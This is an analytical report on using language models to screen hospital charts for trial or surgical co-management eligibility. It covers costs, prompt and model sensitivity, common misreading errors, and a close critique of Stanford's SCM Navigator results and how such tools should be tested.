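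In daily use, the median Scout task cost $1.51 when users searched a patient's entire history and 13 cents when they searched the last 30 days. The means, which matter more for a budget, were $3.70 and 49 cents. Users chose the period themselves, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of questions they asked. Duke removed the all-time option by July 2026 and offered a two-year window instead, although users can still enter earlier dates. Prices have also fallen quickly, and by September the median across all tasks was 9 cents.

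How far back the records should go depends on the criterion. A two-year window should cover current cancer treatment but could miss a stroke from five years ago. To test its choice of records, a hospital could screen a few hundred past patients twice, once with the selected notes and once with as much of the chart as the model accepts. Staff would then read the charts of every patient whose eligibility label differed between the two runs.

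### One criterion per call or all at once

A model can assess all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Wornow and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare these options on the 86 n2c2 evaluation patients, and also compared sending a patient's notes together with sending them one at a time. The table gives the F1 score that the n2c2 organizers used for ranking. The cost per patient is the total cost divided by 86.

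| Criteria in each call | Notes in each call | Total calls | F1 | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | All | 86 | 0.90 | $0.87 |
| All 13 | One | 377 | 0.93 | $1.55 |
| One | All | 1,118 | 0.92 | $9.08 |
| One | One | 4,901 | 0.92 | $11.88 |

Separate calls cost much more because the system sends the same notes 13 times. They did not improve this F1 score, but assessing one criterion at a time with all the notes scored highest, at 0.85, on a version of F1 that gives rare criteria as much weight as common ones. The two cheapest methods scored 0.80 and 0.81, so separate calls may be worthwhile for a criterion that few patients meet.

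These prices date from January 2024, but resending the record still costs extra. Callies and colleagues assess one criterion per call and cite a median of 49 criteria per trial in 2016–2020. Assessing 49 criteria at 9 to 15 cents each would cost $4.41 to $7.35 per patient. In tests by He and colleagues, batching barely affected JEV's accuracy and reduced the estimated cost of 1,000 MIMIC-IV questions from about 21 cents to 2 cents.

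TrialGPT, described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, uses one prompt for inclusion criteria and another for exclusion criteria, which avoids mixing their two sets of labels.

For a rubric as short as Stanford's, the best starting point is a single call that returns a separate answer for each criterion. If the model often gets one criterion wrong in testing, developers can move that criterion to its own call.

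### How much the wording, model and schema matter

Changing the prompt or model can change the answers even when the records and criteria stay the same. Murin measured this in June 2026 using hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. For each of 17 findings, such as kidney injury and cognitive impairment, the model had to answer "yes" if the summary recorded it, "no" if the summary explicitly ruled it out, and "not documented" if the summary did not mention it. The model also chose the main reason for admission from a list of 47.

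Murin wrote three prompts with the same definitions. The first described the task in prose, the second required the model to quote evidence before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, using settings meant to minimize random variation. The study had no human reference labels, so it measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were right.

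The table gives the median Cohen's kappa across the findings. The last column treats "no" and "not documented" as the same answer.

| What changed | Three possible answers | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Model, with the same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Changing the model affected both the answers and the main reason chosen for admission more than changing the prompt did. With GPT-5.4, a different prompt changed the chosen reason in about one summary in eight, but switching between the two models changed it in nearly half.

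When the smaller model processed a larger set of 6,500 summaries, the prompts disagreed mainly about whether a summary had addressed the question. Of the disagreements, 69% were between "no" and "not documented", 29% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". On a separate question about mental status, the questionnaire was more likely than the evidence-first prompt to produce an answer of normal cognition when a cognitive assessment was missing. A screening tool that did this could miss patients with dementia.

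Merging the two answers makes the output more consistent but hides gaps a reviewer may need to investigate. Murin suggests recording in a separate field whether the note addresses the finding. The three prompts may also agree more than independently written ones would, because Murin had an automated process revise the questionnaire where it disagreed with the other two.

Hospitals should treat a new model as a change to the screening tool, even if the prompt stays the same. Staff should keep a fixed model version where possible. Before switching, they can run the old and new models on the same charts and review the patients for whom their answers differ.

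Clinicians who write their own prompts often leave out instructions for missing information. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to classify the prompts in 80,465 Scout tasks by physicians, nurses and other staff, and found such an instruction in 12,164 (15.1%). One prompt, for example, told Scout to enter "N/A" for anything it could not find. The figure counts a prompt each time someone used it and covers every kind of task, including summaries, where the instruction may matter less. It does not measure how often prompts for checking eligibility include one.

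A hospital that lets clinicians write screening prompts can put the rule for missing information in the system prompt, so that it applies even when they leave it out. Duke used Scout's system prompt this way to extend a ban on dose calculations to all users. The developers had first banned them in a discharge summary task, after reviewers found errors in how it added up drug doses.

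## How models misread charts

A language model can give the wrong answer even when its input includes the sentence that shows whether the patient meets a criterion. Wang and colleagues attributed two of SCM Navigator's 19 apparent misses to this kind of error. A reviewer can usually see what went wrong by comparing the answer with the chart. The table gives an invented example of each main type of error.

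| Type of error | Invented chart excerpt | Wrong reading | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Denies chest pain, palpitations, leg swelling. Reports abdominal pain." | The patient has chest pain | "Denies" applies to the whole list |
| Family history | "FH: mother T2DM, brother MI at 45. PMH: migraine." | The patient has diabetes | The diabetes is under the family history heading |
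| Old condition | "CT head: old cerebellar infarct, nothing acute." | The patient is having a stroke now | The word "old" |
| Time window | "March 3, 2026: MI in May 2025, stent placed." | The patient had a heart attack in the past six months | The two dates are at least nine months apart |
| Numbers and units | "Creatinine 110 µmol/L." | The result is above a limit of 1.5 mg/dL | The units differ, and 110 µmol/L is about 1.2 mg/dL |
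| Inference | "Medications: insulin glargine 18 units nightly." | The patient does not have diabetes, because no note names it | Doctors prescribe long-term insulin for diabetes |
| Copied text | "Continue heparin" in the notes for March 1, 2 and 3. Medication record: heparin stopped March 2. | The patient is still receiving heparin on March 3 | The wording never changes, and the medication record contradicts it |
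| Mismatched explanation | "No history of heart failure." | The explanation says the patient does not have heart failure, but the label excludes the patient for it | The explanation supports the opposite label |

FH stands for family history, PMH for past medical history, T2DM for type 2 diabetes, and MI for myocardial infarction (a heart attack). An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. Creatinine is a substance measured in the blood to check kidney function.

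*A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that the field has no accepted classification of these errors, so counts from different studies are hard to compare.

### Two early studies of GPT-4

In *Distilling Large Language Models for Matching Patients to Clinical Trials*, Nievas, Basu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4's answers to train smaller models and sorted the errors in those answers into six types. The patient summaries were short, averaging about 95 words.

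| Error type | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Implicit failure | GPT-4 missed a fact that the summary implied |
| Lack of information | GPT-4 made an assumption about something the summary did not mention |
| Wrong outcome | GPT-4 plainly misjudged the criterion |
| Explanation-output mismatch | The explanation was right but the label was wrong |
| Expert opinion needed | The criterion called for a physician's judgement, but GPT-4 supplied its own answer |
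| Negated criteria | GPT-4 misinterpreted a criterion with negative wording |

Most of the errors were judgements about information missing from the summary, rather than misreadings. The categories also mix causes with symptoms such as "wrong outcome", which means only that the answer was wrong.

*Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* (Beattie, Neufeld et al., 2024) examined errors on individual n2c2 criteria. The system retrieved the five most relevant passages for each criterion and sent them to GPT-4. Across 40 patients, the system was right 87% of the time, but it did much worse on three criteria. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

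| Criterion | Correct answers | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack in the past six months | 26 of 40 | 13 | 1 |
| Dietary supplement in the past two months | 28 of 40 | 2 | 10 |
| Advanced coronary artery disease | 31 of 40 | 9 | 0 |

The researchers blamed the heart attack errors on poor reasoning about dates, because GPT-4 counted heart attacks from outside the six-month window. The 13 false positives fit that explanation. They gave the same reason for the supplement errors, saying that GPT-4 counted supplements patients had taken earlier. But that mistake would produce false positives, and 10 of the 12 supplement errors were false negatives. The retrieval step may have caused some of those, since the researchers found that it sometimes didn't supply the relevant passage.

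The criterion for advanced coronary artery disease requires at least two of four findings. GPT-4 marked it "met" for all 40 patients. It correctly found some of the relevant facts, but nine of the patients did not satisfy the full definition.

### Errors in Stanford's chart summaries

More recent counts come from ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that clinicians can use to ask questions about a patient's record. Shah and colleagues analyzed 719 summaries it wrote between September and December 2025, using an automated method to compare each claim with the record. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half had no more than one error of either kind.

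The team also reviewed errors by hand during a pilot in July 2025. Most were mistakes about the order of events, mix-ups of laboratory values or vital signs, or actions credited to the wrong person. Others were misreadings of the overall plan of care, such as confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem.

Summarizing differs from screening because a summary contains many claims selected by the model, whereas a screening prompt contains a few fixed questions. The Stanford figures are also averages per summary, so they cannot be converted into an error rate per criterion. They are still a useful warning that dates and numbers caused trouble in routine use in 2025.

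### Negation and family history

Recent models can still misread long lists of symptoms. He et al. describe a note with a multi-line list of symptoms that the patient denied, including chest pain, and a separate report of abdominal pain. Qwen Flash answered that the patient had chest pain, whether it received the question alone or in a batch. JEV answered correctly. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often the error occurs.

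Negatively worded criteria can cause a similar problem. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* gives an example from screening research papers, where an exclusion criterion read "The task studied is not a software development task." One model often explained the case correctly but then made the wrong decision. GPT-4.1-mini did not have this problem.

A common remedy is to reword negative criteria as positive ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* did this along with several other changes to the criteria, so the benefit of the rewording alone is unknown. In chart screening, if a trial requires "no active infection", the prompt could ask whether the patient has an active infection, and code could then apply the answer to the requirement.

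Family history errors can occur in the answer key as well as in a model's output. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions about the records of 43 hospital patients, with reference answers that began as automatically generated labels. Eight of those answers gave the patient a disease that the chart listed under family history, so a model that read these charts correctly would have lost points.

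Stinard also tested a remedy in which software labels each fact in the chart as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, historical or family history. The software then selects facts to suit the question, so a question about current illness draws on current facts. On 50 questions where two outside physicians agreed in their ratings, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with this system than without it.

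That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the labels, because Claude received no patient data without the system. Ordinary retrieval by meaning is a fairer baseline, and the system scored about 9 points higher than it on 362 questions graded by keyword matching. The labels improved overall accuracy only when the software also selected facts by question type.

A simpler precaution, which appears to be untested, is to have the model copy the section heading along with its quote. A reviewer who sees only "T2DM" could easily accept it as evidence that the patient has type 2 diabetes, but "FH: mother T2DM" shows that the diagnosis is the mother's.

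### Old conditions and time windows

A single word can determine whether a chart describes a current condition. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) used a language model to mark sentences in radiology reports that contained information about change over time. Reviewers classified 30 of the model's mistakes as true errors, and 28 of those came from ignoring time-related words such as "old".

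Models have more chances to make errors when a patient's history is longer. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to build timelines from mental health notes. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors across 52 notes, and 50 of the notes had at least one. In 151 cases, the system tied a medication from before the patient's admission too closely to the admission. A screening tool that did this could count a drug the patient has stopped taking as a current medication.

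The sequence of events may also be spread over several sentences. In one question, He and colleagues asked whether a patient had symptoms of pancreatitis within a certain period before going to the hospital. The note dated the start of the symptoms to several days before the patient first went to a hospital, then described the diagnosis and a transfer. Qwen Flash combined these facts correctly, but JEV answered that the information was insufficient.

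Having code calculate time windows prevents subtraction errors, but the model still has to supply the right date. *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test on synthetic health data, asked GPT-5.2 for a person's average resting heart rate in the 14 days before an event. The model found the right event but counted back from its end instead of its start, so the window included part of the event. Models with access to tools made this kind of error systematically.

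A reviewer can catch a mistake about a time window if the rubric specifies the date to count from and the model returns the event's date with a quote. No study seems to have directly tested combining these steps with code to check time windows in hospital charts.

### Numbers and units

A model can find the right laboratory result and still compare it wrongly with a limit. In another of He and colleagues' examples, a patient's sodium results at admission and discharge were both below the threshold in the question. Qwen Flash wrongly answered "met" when it received the question alone, but answered "not met" in the batched run. The researchers could not tell whether it had misread the values or compared them incorrectly.

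In the n2c2 results, GPT-4 missed 5 of the 17 patients who met the creatinine criterion and 5 of the 12 who met the criterion for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Here too, some of the misses may have been retrieval failures, in which GPT-4 never received the test result.

The best remedy is to take laboratory results from coded fields, which store the value and unit separately. If a result appears only in a note, the model can copy the number, unit and date, and code can convert the unit and compare the result with the limit in the criterion. Kern's TrialTriage divides the work this way, but its short invented cases did not test whether a model can choose the right number from a long chart.

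Code can also reject values outside a plausible range. This would catch a creatinine of 110 mg/dL, which is far above normal, but would miss a plausible value from the wrong date.

### Facts that must be inferred

A medication list can imply a diagnosis that no note states. Long-term insulin is strong evidence of diabetes, but metformin is weaker evidence because doctors also prescribe it for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome. Propranolol can treat high blood pressure, migraine or tremor. A model can therefore miss a diagnosis that the medications support or infer one that they don't.

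A model that took Stanford's ban on inferring missing details literally might not count insulin as evidence of diabetes.

Nievas and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether models do worse on criteria that require inference. They write that every model did worse on these criteria, but their results table shows GPT-4 getting 75% of them right, compared with 59% of the criteria that the summary addressed directly.

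Models can also make the opposite mistake of treating a suspicion as a diagnosis. He and colleagues describe a patient whose scan suggested possible cancer but who had no confirmed diagnosis. Qwen Flash classified the cancer criterion as met in both of its runs, and JEV did so in one of two. In another case, a patient had several symptoms of a syndrome, but the summary did not say how long they had lasted. Qwen Flash classified the criterion as met, although it required a minimum duration.

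Clinicians can write the permitted inferences into the rubric, for example that insulin counts as evidence of diabetes but metformin alone does not. The n2c2 study by Beattie and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that this helps. With structured output, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time when people had written the guidance in its prompt and 77% when GPT-4 had written it. The difference almost disappeared (86% against 85%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The guidance also covered much more than inference, and the researchers did not test a prompt without guidance.

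### Text copied forward

Hospital staff often start a new note by copying an old one, so a statement can stay in the chart long after it has stopped being true. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of text in resident physicians' notes rose from 42% to 56%. Over the whole period, the residents typed or dictated only 16% of the text.

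The researchers then checked the copied text in 173 notes against sources such as medication records and radiology reports. They found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). In 320 cases, the text omitted something, such as an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 143 errors contradicted what had happened, and 58 were outdated statements. One note contained the phrase "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the previous 24 hours. Only one reviewer checked the text, so the exact counts are uncertain.

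Some errors are in the chart itself, so a model that reads the note perfectly will still repeat them. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models have limited ability to tell whether medication lists and medical histories carried forward from earlier notes are still accurate.

Repetition is common outside intensive care too. *CARE* (2026) found that about 20% of the sentences in its hospital notes repeated earlier text from the same admission, and that 484 of 500 admissions contained at least one repeat.

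Removing copied text saves money but has not been shown to prevent misreadings. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of a repeated passage. TRACE shortened the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47%. The accuracy of the facts that models extracted hardly changed (average F1 scores moved by −0.009 to +0.004). The first copy shows when someone wrote a statement, but not whether it is still true.

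Text written by AI may create a new version of the problem. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes an experiment that added text to the records of 300 hospital admissions and had models summarize each patient's stay. Adding text copied from earlier notes barely affected the models' output, while adding AI-written summaries of the same length made it slightly worse. The experiment tested the effect of more text and did not separately test copied statements that had become outdated.

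In a second experiment, the researchers planted a diagnosis in each record as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model repeated it in 25% of summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Nearly all of these summaries still called the diagnosis possible. However, a clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported by the record.

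The rubric should state whether a possible diagnosis counts. The tool can also compare statements about current treatment with the hospital's medication record, which would catch the heparin error in the opening table. Nobody appears to have tested that check as a remedy for copied text.

### Explanations that do not match the label

When a model gives a correct explanation but the wrong label, a reviewer can easily notice the error, but software that reads only the label will miss it. If code calculates the patient's label from the criterion-level answers, the label cannot contradict those answers. An answer can still contradict its own explanation, and checking for that requires a person or another model call.

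Models can also cite evidence that does not exist when they explain their decisions. In the 2024 n2c2 study, GPT-3.5 sometimes cited facts that were absent from the patient's record or came from the prompt. GPT-4 did this far less often, which is one of the clearer improvements between model generations. Later results from a system that cites its sources are also encouraging.

Duke's Scout links every claim to the passage or data behind it. Yeh and colleagues report that a manual review of 187 claims from its randomized trial in late 2025 found no fabricated content, though with a sample of that size the true fabrication rate could be as high as about 2%. The review didn't compare Scout with a version that lacked the links, so it doesn't measure how much they helped.

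A model can quote a chart accurately and still misread it. For example, it might cite "Mother T2DM" as evidence that the patient has diabetes, when the diagnosis is the mother's. The quote would still pass an automatic check that the words appear in the chart.

### Asking a second time

Running the same prompt again can reveal unstable answers. He and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared asking questions separately with asking them in batches. Qwen Flash's answers changed on 77 of the 952 MIMIC-IV questions, and JEV's changed on 13. Some of these changes may have been random.

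Running the model repeatedly will not catch an error it makes every time, such as Claude Opus 4.6's errors in Simpson and colleagues' immigration scenarios. A hospital can send a patient's chart to a reviewer when the answers differ, but answers that agree can still be wrong.

Answers with high confidence scores can also be wrong. When JEV gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong in 20 of 172 cases on the batched MIMIC-III questions and 19 of 560 on the MIMIC-IV questions.

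Having a different model check the work may help, but the second model can also miss some types of error. *CliniCIRCA* used a language model to check its timelines and found 602 timing errors, almost as many as the 608 found by human reviewers. But the model missed 169 of the 175 cases where the system had tied a standing fact, or one from before admission, too closely to the admission. It also reported 200 errors that the reviewers had not. A hospital that wants to use a second model as a checker should therefore compare, for each type of error, the individual errors the model finds with those people find.

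## What happened when Stanford used the three labels on surgical patients

Wang and colleagues first compared SCM Navigator's labels with a careful review of 232 past cases, then put the tool into routine use and recorded whether hospitalists agreed with it. It labeled 6,193 cases in about six months. When hospitalists gave feedback, they almost always agreed with a Negative label, but they declined about four in ten of the patients the tool had flagged.

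### Choosing a model on past cases

In the first phase, three reviewers agreed on which of the 232 patients were eligible for co-management. The team ran the workflow with five language models and compared each model's results with this consensus. They also scored the yes-or-no decisions that physicians had made about the same patients in their ordinary work.

The team chose o3-mini, which had an accuracy of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.91. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of eligible and ineligible patients, so o3-mini's specificity must have been about 0.96 or higher.

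The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-4o-mini flagged no ineligible patients but found only 23% of the eligible ones. In another Stanford project, described in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), the same model screened charts for infections after surgery. It found every infection but had a specificity of only 69.4%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that flags too few patients for one service will do the same for another.

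Routine triage by physicians had a sensitivity of 0.55, meaning they rejected nearly half of the patients the reviewers considered eligible. They also had slightly fewer false positives than o3-mini. The physicians probably overlooked some of the missed patients. Others may have met the criteria on paper but seemed healthy enough for the surgeons to manage alone. Disagreements of this second kind also occurred after launch, but the study then counted them as the tool's mistakes.

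The first-phase figures probably overstate how well the model would perform on new cases, because the team refined the prompts during this phase and chose the model using the same 232 cases. The published comparison also seems to contain an error. The figures for physicians and for GPT-4o-mini imply different shares of eligible patients, although both should cover the same cases.

### Six months of routine use

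The table shows the results after launch. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the cases with feedback.

| Label | All cases | Cases with feedback | Hospitalist said "Yes" | Hospitalist said "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 (63%) | 163 (37%) |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 (23%) | 40 (77%) |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 (3%) | 571 (97%) |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 (28%) | 774 (72%) |

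The tool flagged 284 of the 303 patients whom hospitalists wanted to co-manage, a sensitivity of 94% (95% confidence interval, 91% to 96%). It gave a Negative label to 571 of the 774 they declined, a specificity of 74% (71% to 77%). The positive predictive value was 58% and the negative predictive value was 97%.

These figures describe only the 17% of cases with feedback. Hospitalists responded to 31% of flagged cases and 13% of Negative ones, and they could see the label before deciding. Sensitivity and specificity across all 6,193 cases may therefore differ.

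#### Whether Maybe was useful

Only 2.5% of patients were labeled Maybe, probably because diabetes or hypertension alone is enough for Affirmative. Some of the Maybe labels may reflect software failures rather than borderline cases.

Hospitalists confirmed 12 of the 52 Maybe patients they gave feedback on. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 36%, but even the low end is well above the 3% for Negative patients. The label therefore separated a middle group from the other two, as its designers intended.

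Ignoring every Maybe would have saved 52 reviews but missed those 12 patients. Sensitivity would have fallen from 94% to 90%, and specificity risen from 74% to 79%. Reading about four extra charts to find one more patient seems worthwhile for a service with so few Maybes, although a hospital whose rubric produced hundreds of them might decide otherwise.

#### Figures that do not match

The study's text contradicts its own results in three places, and the counts in the table explain each one.

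The 1,582 flagged patients were 26% of the 6,193 cases. The abstract gives the correct count but puts it at 23%, which is the share labeled Affirmative. A conference poster by Pandya, Liang and colleagues, *Creation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Screen Surgical Patients*, supports the higher figure, reporting that 1,588 of 6,221 cases (25.5%) were flagged over nearly the same period.

The number of false positives appears as both 203 and 163, and specificity as both 74% and 78%. The count of 163 leaves out the 40 Maybe patients whom hospitalists declined. The 78% comes from dividing the 571 correct Negatives by 571 plus 163, which excludes those 40 patients entirely. The correct figures are 203 and 74%, because the study counts Maybe as a flag everywhere else.

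Shah and colleagues earlier reported 77.9% positive feedback on the tool, which they defined as a clinician agreeing that a patient may be suitable for the service. In the later data, hospitalists agreed with only 58% of flags but 79% of all labels, which suggests that the earlier figure included agreement on Negatives, despite that definition.

### Why hospitalists declined flagged patients

Wang and colleagues sorted the hospitalists' comments on the 203 false positives into groups. In the largest group, with 76 cases, the patient met the criteria but the hospitalist did not consider the patient complex enough to need co-management.

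Another 73 patients were unsuitable for practical reasons:

- 30 were going to a level of care that the service does not cover, such as intensive care
- 22 were under the wrong surgical or medical service
- 11 belonged to an outside physician group
- 10 had their operations changed to outpatient procedures

These causes account for 149 of the 203 cases. The other 54 have no listed cause, possibly because the hospitalist left the comment box empty.

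The 73 practical cases had little to do with reading charts. The anesthesia note and medication list may not show which floor a patient will go to after surgery, and the prompt did not include that question. If code had filtered out all 73, specificity would have risen from 74% to 83%, and hospitalists would have confirmed 69% of flagged patients instead of 58%. Code could not have filtered out all of them, because surgeons sometimes change their plans after the tool has run. The 11 patients from the outside group are harder to explain, since the tool has a rule that should label them Negative. Either the coded field was wrong or missing for those patients, or the team added the rule after some of them had been screened.

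In a count of 2,453 cases from the first months of use, the tool flagged 52% of patients and had a specificity of only 0.41. Stanford's team traced 83 of the 136 false positives in that count to problems such as outpatient operations that should never have reached the model. By the March 2026 report, the tool flagged half that share of patients and its specificity had reached 0.74, although the model was still o3-mini. Better filtering is the most likely reason, because code now removes most of these patients before the model screens them, but the team may also have changed the prompt.

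#### The two samples of 15

The tool may have been right about some of the 76 patients whom hospitalists judged insufficiently complex. The researchers randomly chose 30 of the 76 for a closer look. Hospitalists had treated 15 of these patients later in the same hospital stay and had never treated the other 15.

| Reviewers' explanation | Later treated by hospitalists | Never treated by hospitalists |
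|---|---|---|
| The physician made an error | 6 | 6 |
| Physicians differ in whom they choose to see | 5 | 9 |
| Hospitalists were already following the patient | 2 | 0 |
| The patient was under a nonsurgical service at first | 1 | 0 |
| The physician correctly expected a move to intensive care | 1 | 0 |

In the cases the reviewers called errors, the physician had overlooked something important, such as atrial fibrillation or diabetes that required insulin. The reviewers found six errors in each group, or 40%. If that rate held for all 76 patients, about 30 of the false positives would really have been eligible, and the share of correct flags would rise from 58% to 64%. With a sample of only 30, though, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

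The cases attributed to practice style are less clear. One elderly patient had hypertension, high cholesterol and prediabetes. The physician decided not to see the patient, but the surgeons asked for help after the patient needed oxygen. That doesn't prove the first decision was wrong, because many similar patients recover without trouble. If Stanford removed hypertension from the Affirmative list, the tool would raise fewer flags that hospitalists find unnecessary, but it would also miss some patients who, like this one, later need a hospitalist.

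Pandya and colleagues write that many of the patients whom physicians first declined were later referred to the service during the same admission. Judging by the sample, this happened to at least 15 of the 76, or one in five. Hospitalists had been following two of those 15 all along, so there may have been fewer real reversals.

### The 19 apparent misses

A missed patient matters more than an unnecessary flag, because a hospitalist who trusts a Negative label may never open the chart. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 19 cases in which the tool returned Negative but the hospitalist selected "Yes".

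| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | 7 | The patient had a problem that the rubric did not list, such as active substance use |
| Outside physician group | 3 | The tool correctly excluded the patient, but the hospitalist may not have seen the group label |
| Form error | 3 | The hospitalist selected "Yes" for a patient who met no known criterion, possibly by mistake |
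| Thin or absent anesthesia note | 2 | The note omitted serious conditions |
| Later complication | 2 | The patient became ill after the tool had run, for example with low blood pressure after surgery |
| Model error | 2 | The note clearly documented a qualifying condition, but the model returned Negative |

The researchers count eight of the 19 as correct Negatives. That total must include the two patients with later complications, along with the three from the outside group and the three form errors. It is fair not to count complications that had not happened yet as errors by the tool, but someone still has to watch for patients who become eligible after the screening.

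The remaining 11 patients are real misses. Treating the other eight as correct Negatives would raise sensitivity from 94% to 96%.

The model caused two of the 11 errors, and the other nine came from how Stanford's team designed the tool. Their rubric left out substance use, and they chose to rely on the anesthesia note. Either kind of error can leave a patient without a hospitalist, so the difference matters mainly for repairs. The team can add a condition to the rubric with a line of text, and they can have the tool search the rest of the chart when the note lacks detail. The model's misreadings are harder to fix because the developers may not know what caused them.

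### Were criteria and workflow to blame?

Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements came from gaps in the criteria, hospital workflow and differences between physicians, and that few came from the model misreading charts. The evidence for this is fairly good. Model error explained 2 of the 19 apparent misses, and the reviewers attributed none of the 30 false positives they examined to it. In the largest group of false positives, the model had correctly followed the prompt, because the patients had the conditions it listed.

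The jump in specificity after the early months also suggests that o3-mini was not misreading large numbers of charts. If it had been, removing outpatient cases would not have helped nearly as much.

But the samples are small. Two errors in 19 is 11%, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The 30 reviewed false positives were all cases that hospitalists had judged insufficiently complex. Nobody reported a similar review of the 54 cases with no listed cause, where a diagnosis invented by the model might be easiest to overlook.

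The reviewers also had an interest in the result. The Stanford Division of Hospital Medicine's *Moonshot / FIXIT* page, which describes the working group behind the tool, names Jane Wang as the project's lead and lists nine of the study's 12 other authors among the group's leaders and members. Deciding whether a physician made an error or has a different style is a matter of opinion, and people who built a tool may be more inclined to agree with it. The researchers limited the reviewers to information available before the triage decision, which helps. Outside reviewers who did not know the tool's label would have made the findings more convincing.

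The researchers re-reviewed only the cases where the tool and the hospitalist disagreed. This could turn an apparent error into a correct answer, but it couldn't reveal cases where both were wrong. The 571 Negatives on which they agreed could include some of these. Physicians working on their own in the first phase had missed 45% of eligible patients, so a hospitalist's agreement with the tool is weak evidence that a patient did not need the service. Reviewing even 50 of the agreed Negatives would have shown whether this was a serious problem.

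The conclusion is therefore more secure for false positives than for misses. Hospitalists declined many flagged patients because Stanford's criteria were easy to meet and because the tool had no information about where patients were going after surgery. Gaps in the criteria were the most common known cause of misses, but 19 cases are too few to estimate how often o3-mini overlooks a condition that is plainly in the note.

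### What later reports add

A journal version of the study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, and the main results seem unchanged. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the same 6,193 cases, 1,077 responses, sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.74.

The review Barone and colleagues published in October is the most useful outside assessment so far. They count SCM Navigator as one of only two tools they reviewed with direct evidence from real care around the time of surgery. They accept that many disagreements came from the criteria and workflow, and argue that nobody should therefore judge such a system only by how well it classifies text. Their main objections are that the feedback was selective and that physicians knew the tool's recommendation. They also point out that accurate triage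 does not show that patients had fewer complications, or that the tool would work as well at another hospital.

Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events linked to the tool in its first six months. This is reassuring but limited evidence of safety, because most patients labeled Negative had no feedback, and it would often be hard to tell whether a complication happened because a hospitalist was absent.

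A confirmed flag doesn't always lead to co-management either. Shah and colleagues found that the service saw only 50% of the patients hospitalists had confirmed as candidates. They don't explain the gap, but changes of plan, early discharges and a shortage of hospitalists could all contribute. Finding more eligible patients will do little good if the service doesn't see them.

The time saved is also unknown. Before the tool, Stanford's hospitalists spent 63 minutes a day screening the surgical schedule. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, updated in August 2026, lists seven automated tasks at Stanford and gives figures for the work or time saved by six of them. It gives no figure for surgical co-management, stating only that the tool lets hospitalists focus on the right patients. Wang and colleagues report that many hospitalists who gave no feedback used the labels as a first screen, so the tool may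 well save time. But they leave time spent in the health record, complications, length of stay and cost to future studies.

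## How to test a screening tool and read its accuracy figures

A screening tool's accuracy score depends on which charts the testers choose, how people label them and whether anyone checks the patients the tool did not flag. Readers may therefore need to do some arithmetic with a published figure to estimate how many eligible patients the tool will miss.

### Keeping test cases separate

Developers improve a prompt by studying its mistakes, so it usually does better on the charts they studied than on new ones. They need one group of patients for writing the prompt and choosing a model, and a second group whose charts nobody looks at until the prompt and model are final. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, a 2025 study of COVID-19 symptoms in clinical notes, used 351 patients for training, 20 for validation and 299 for the final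 test. The split should be by patient, because two notes about the same person often share text.

Stanford used its 232 historical cases for both development and testing. If developers change a prompt after seeing its errors on the test cases, those cases become development cases too, and the new version needs to be tested on new ones.

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025) tested whether a language model could find patients who had recently been in a long-term care facility. The researchers drew 2,087 notes at random from 359,601 admissions at two hospital systems, and people reviewed every sampled note. This design is worth copying because a random sample includes borderline and badly documented patients in their usual proportions, whereas a hand-picked set tends to leave them out.

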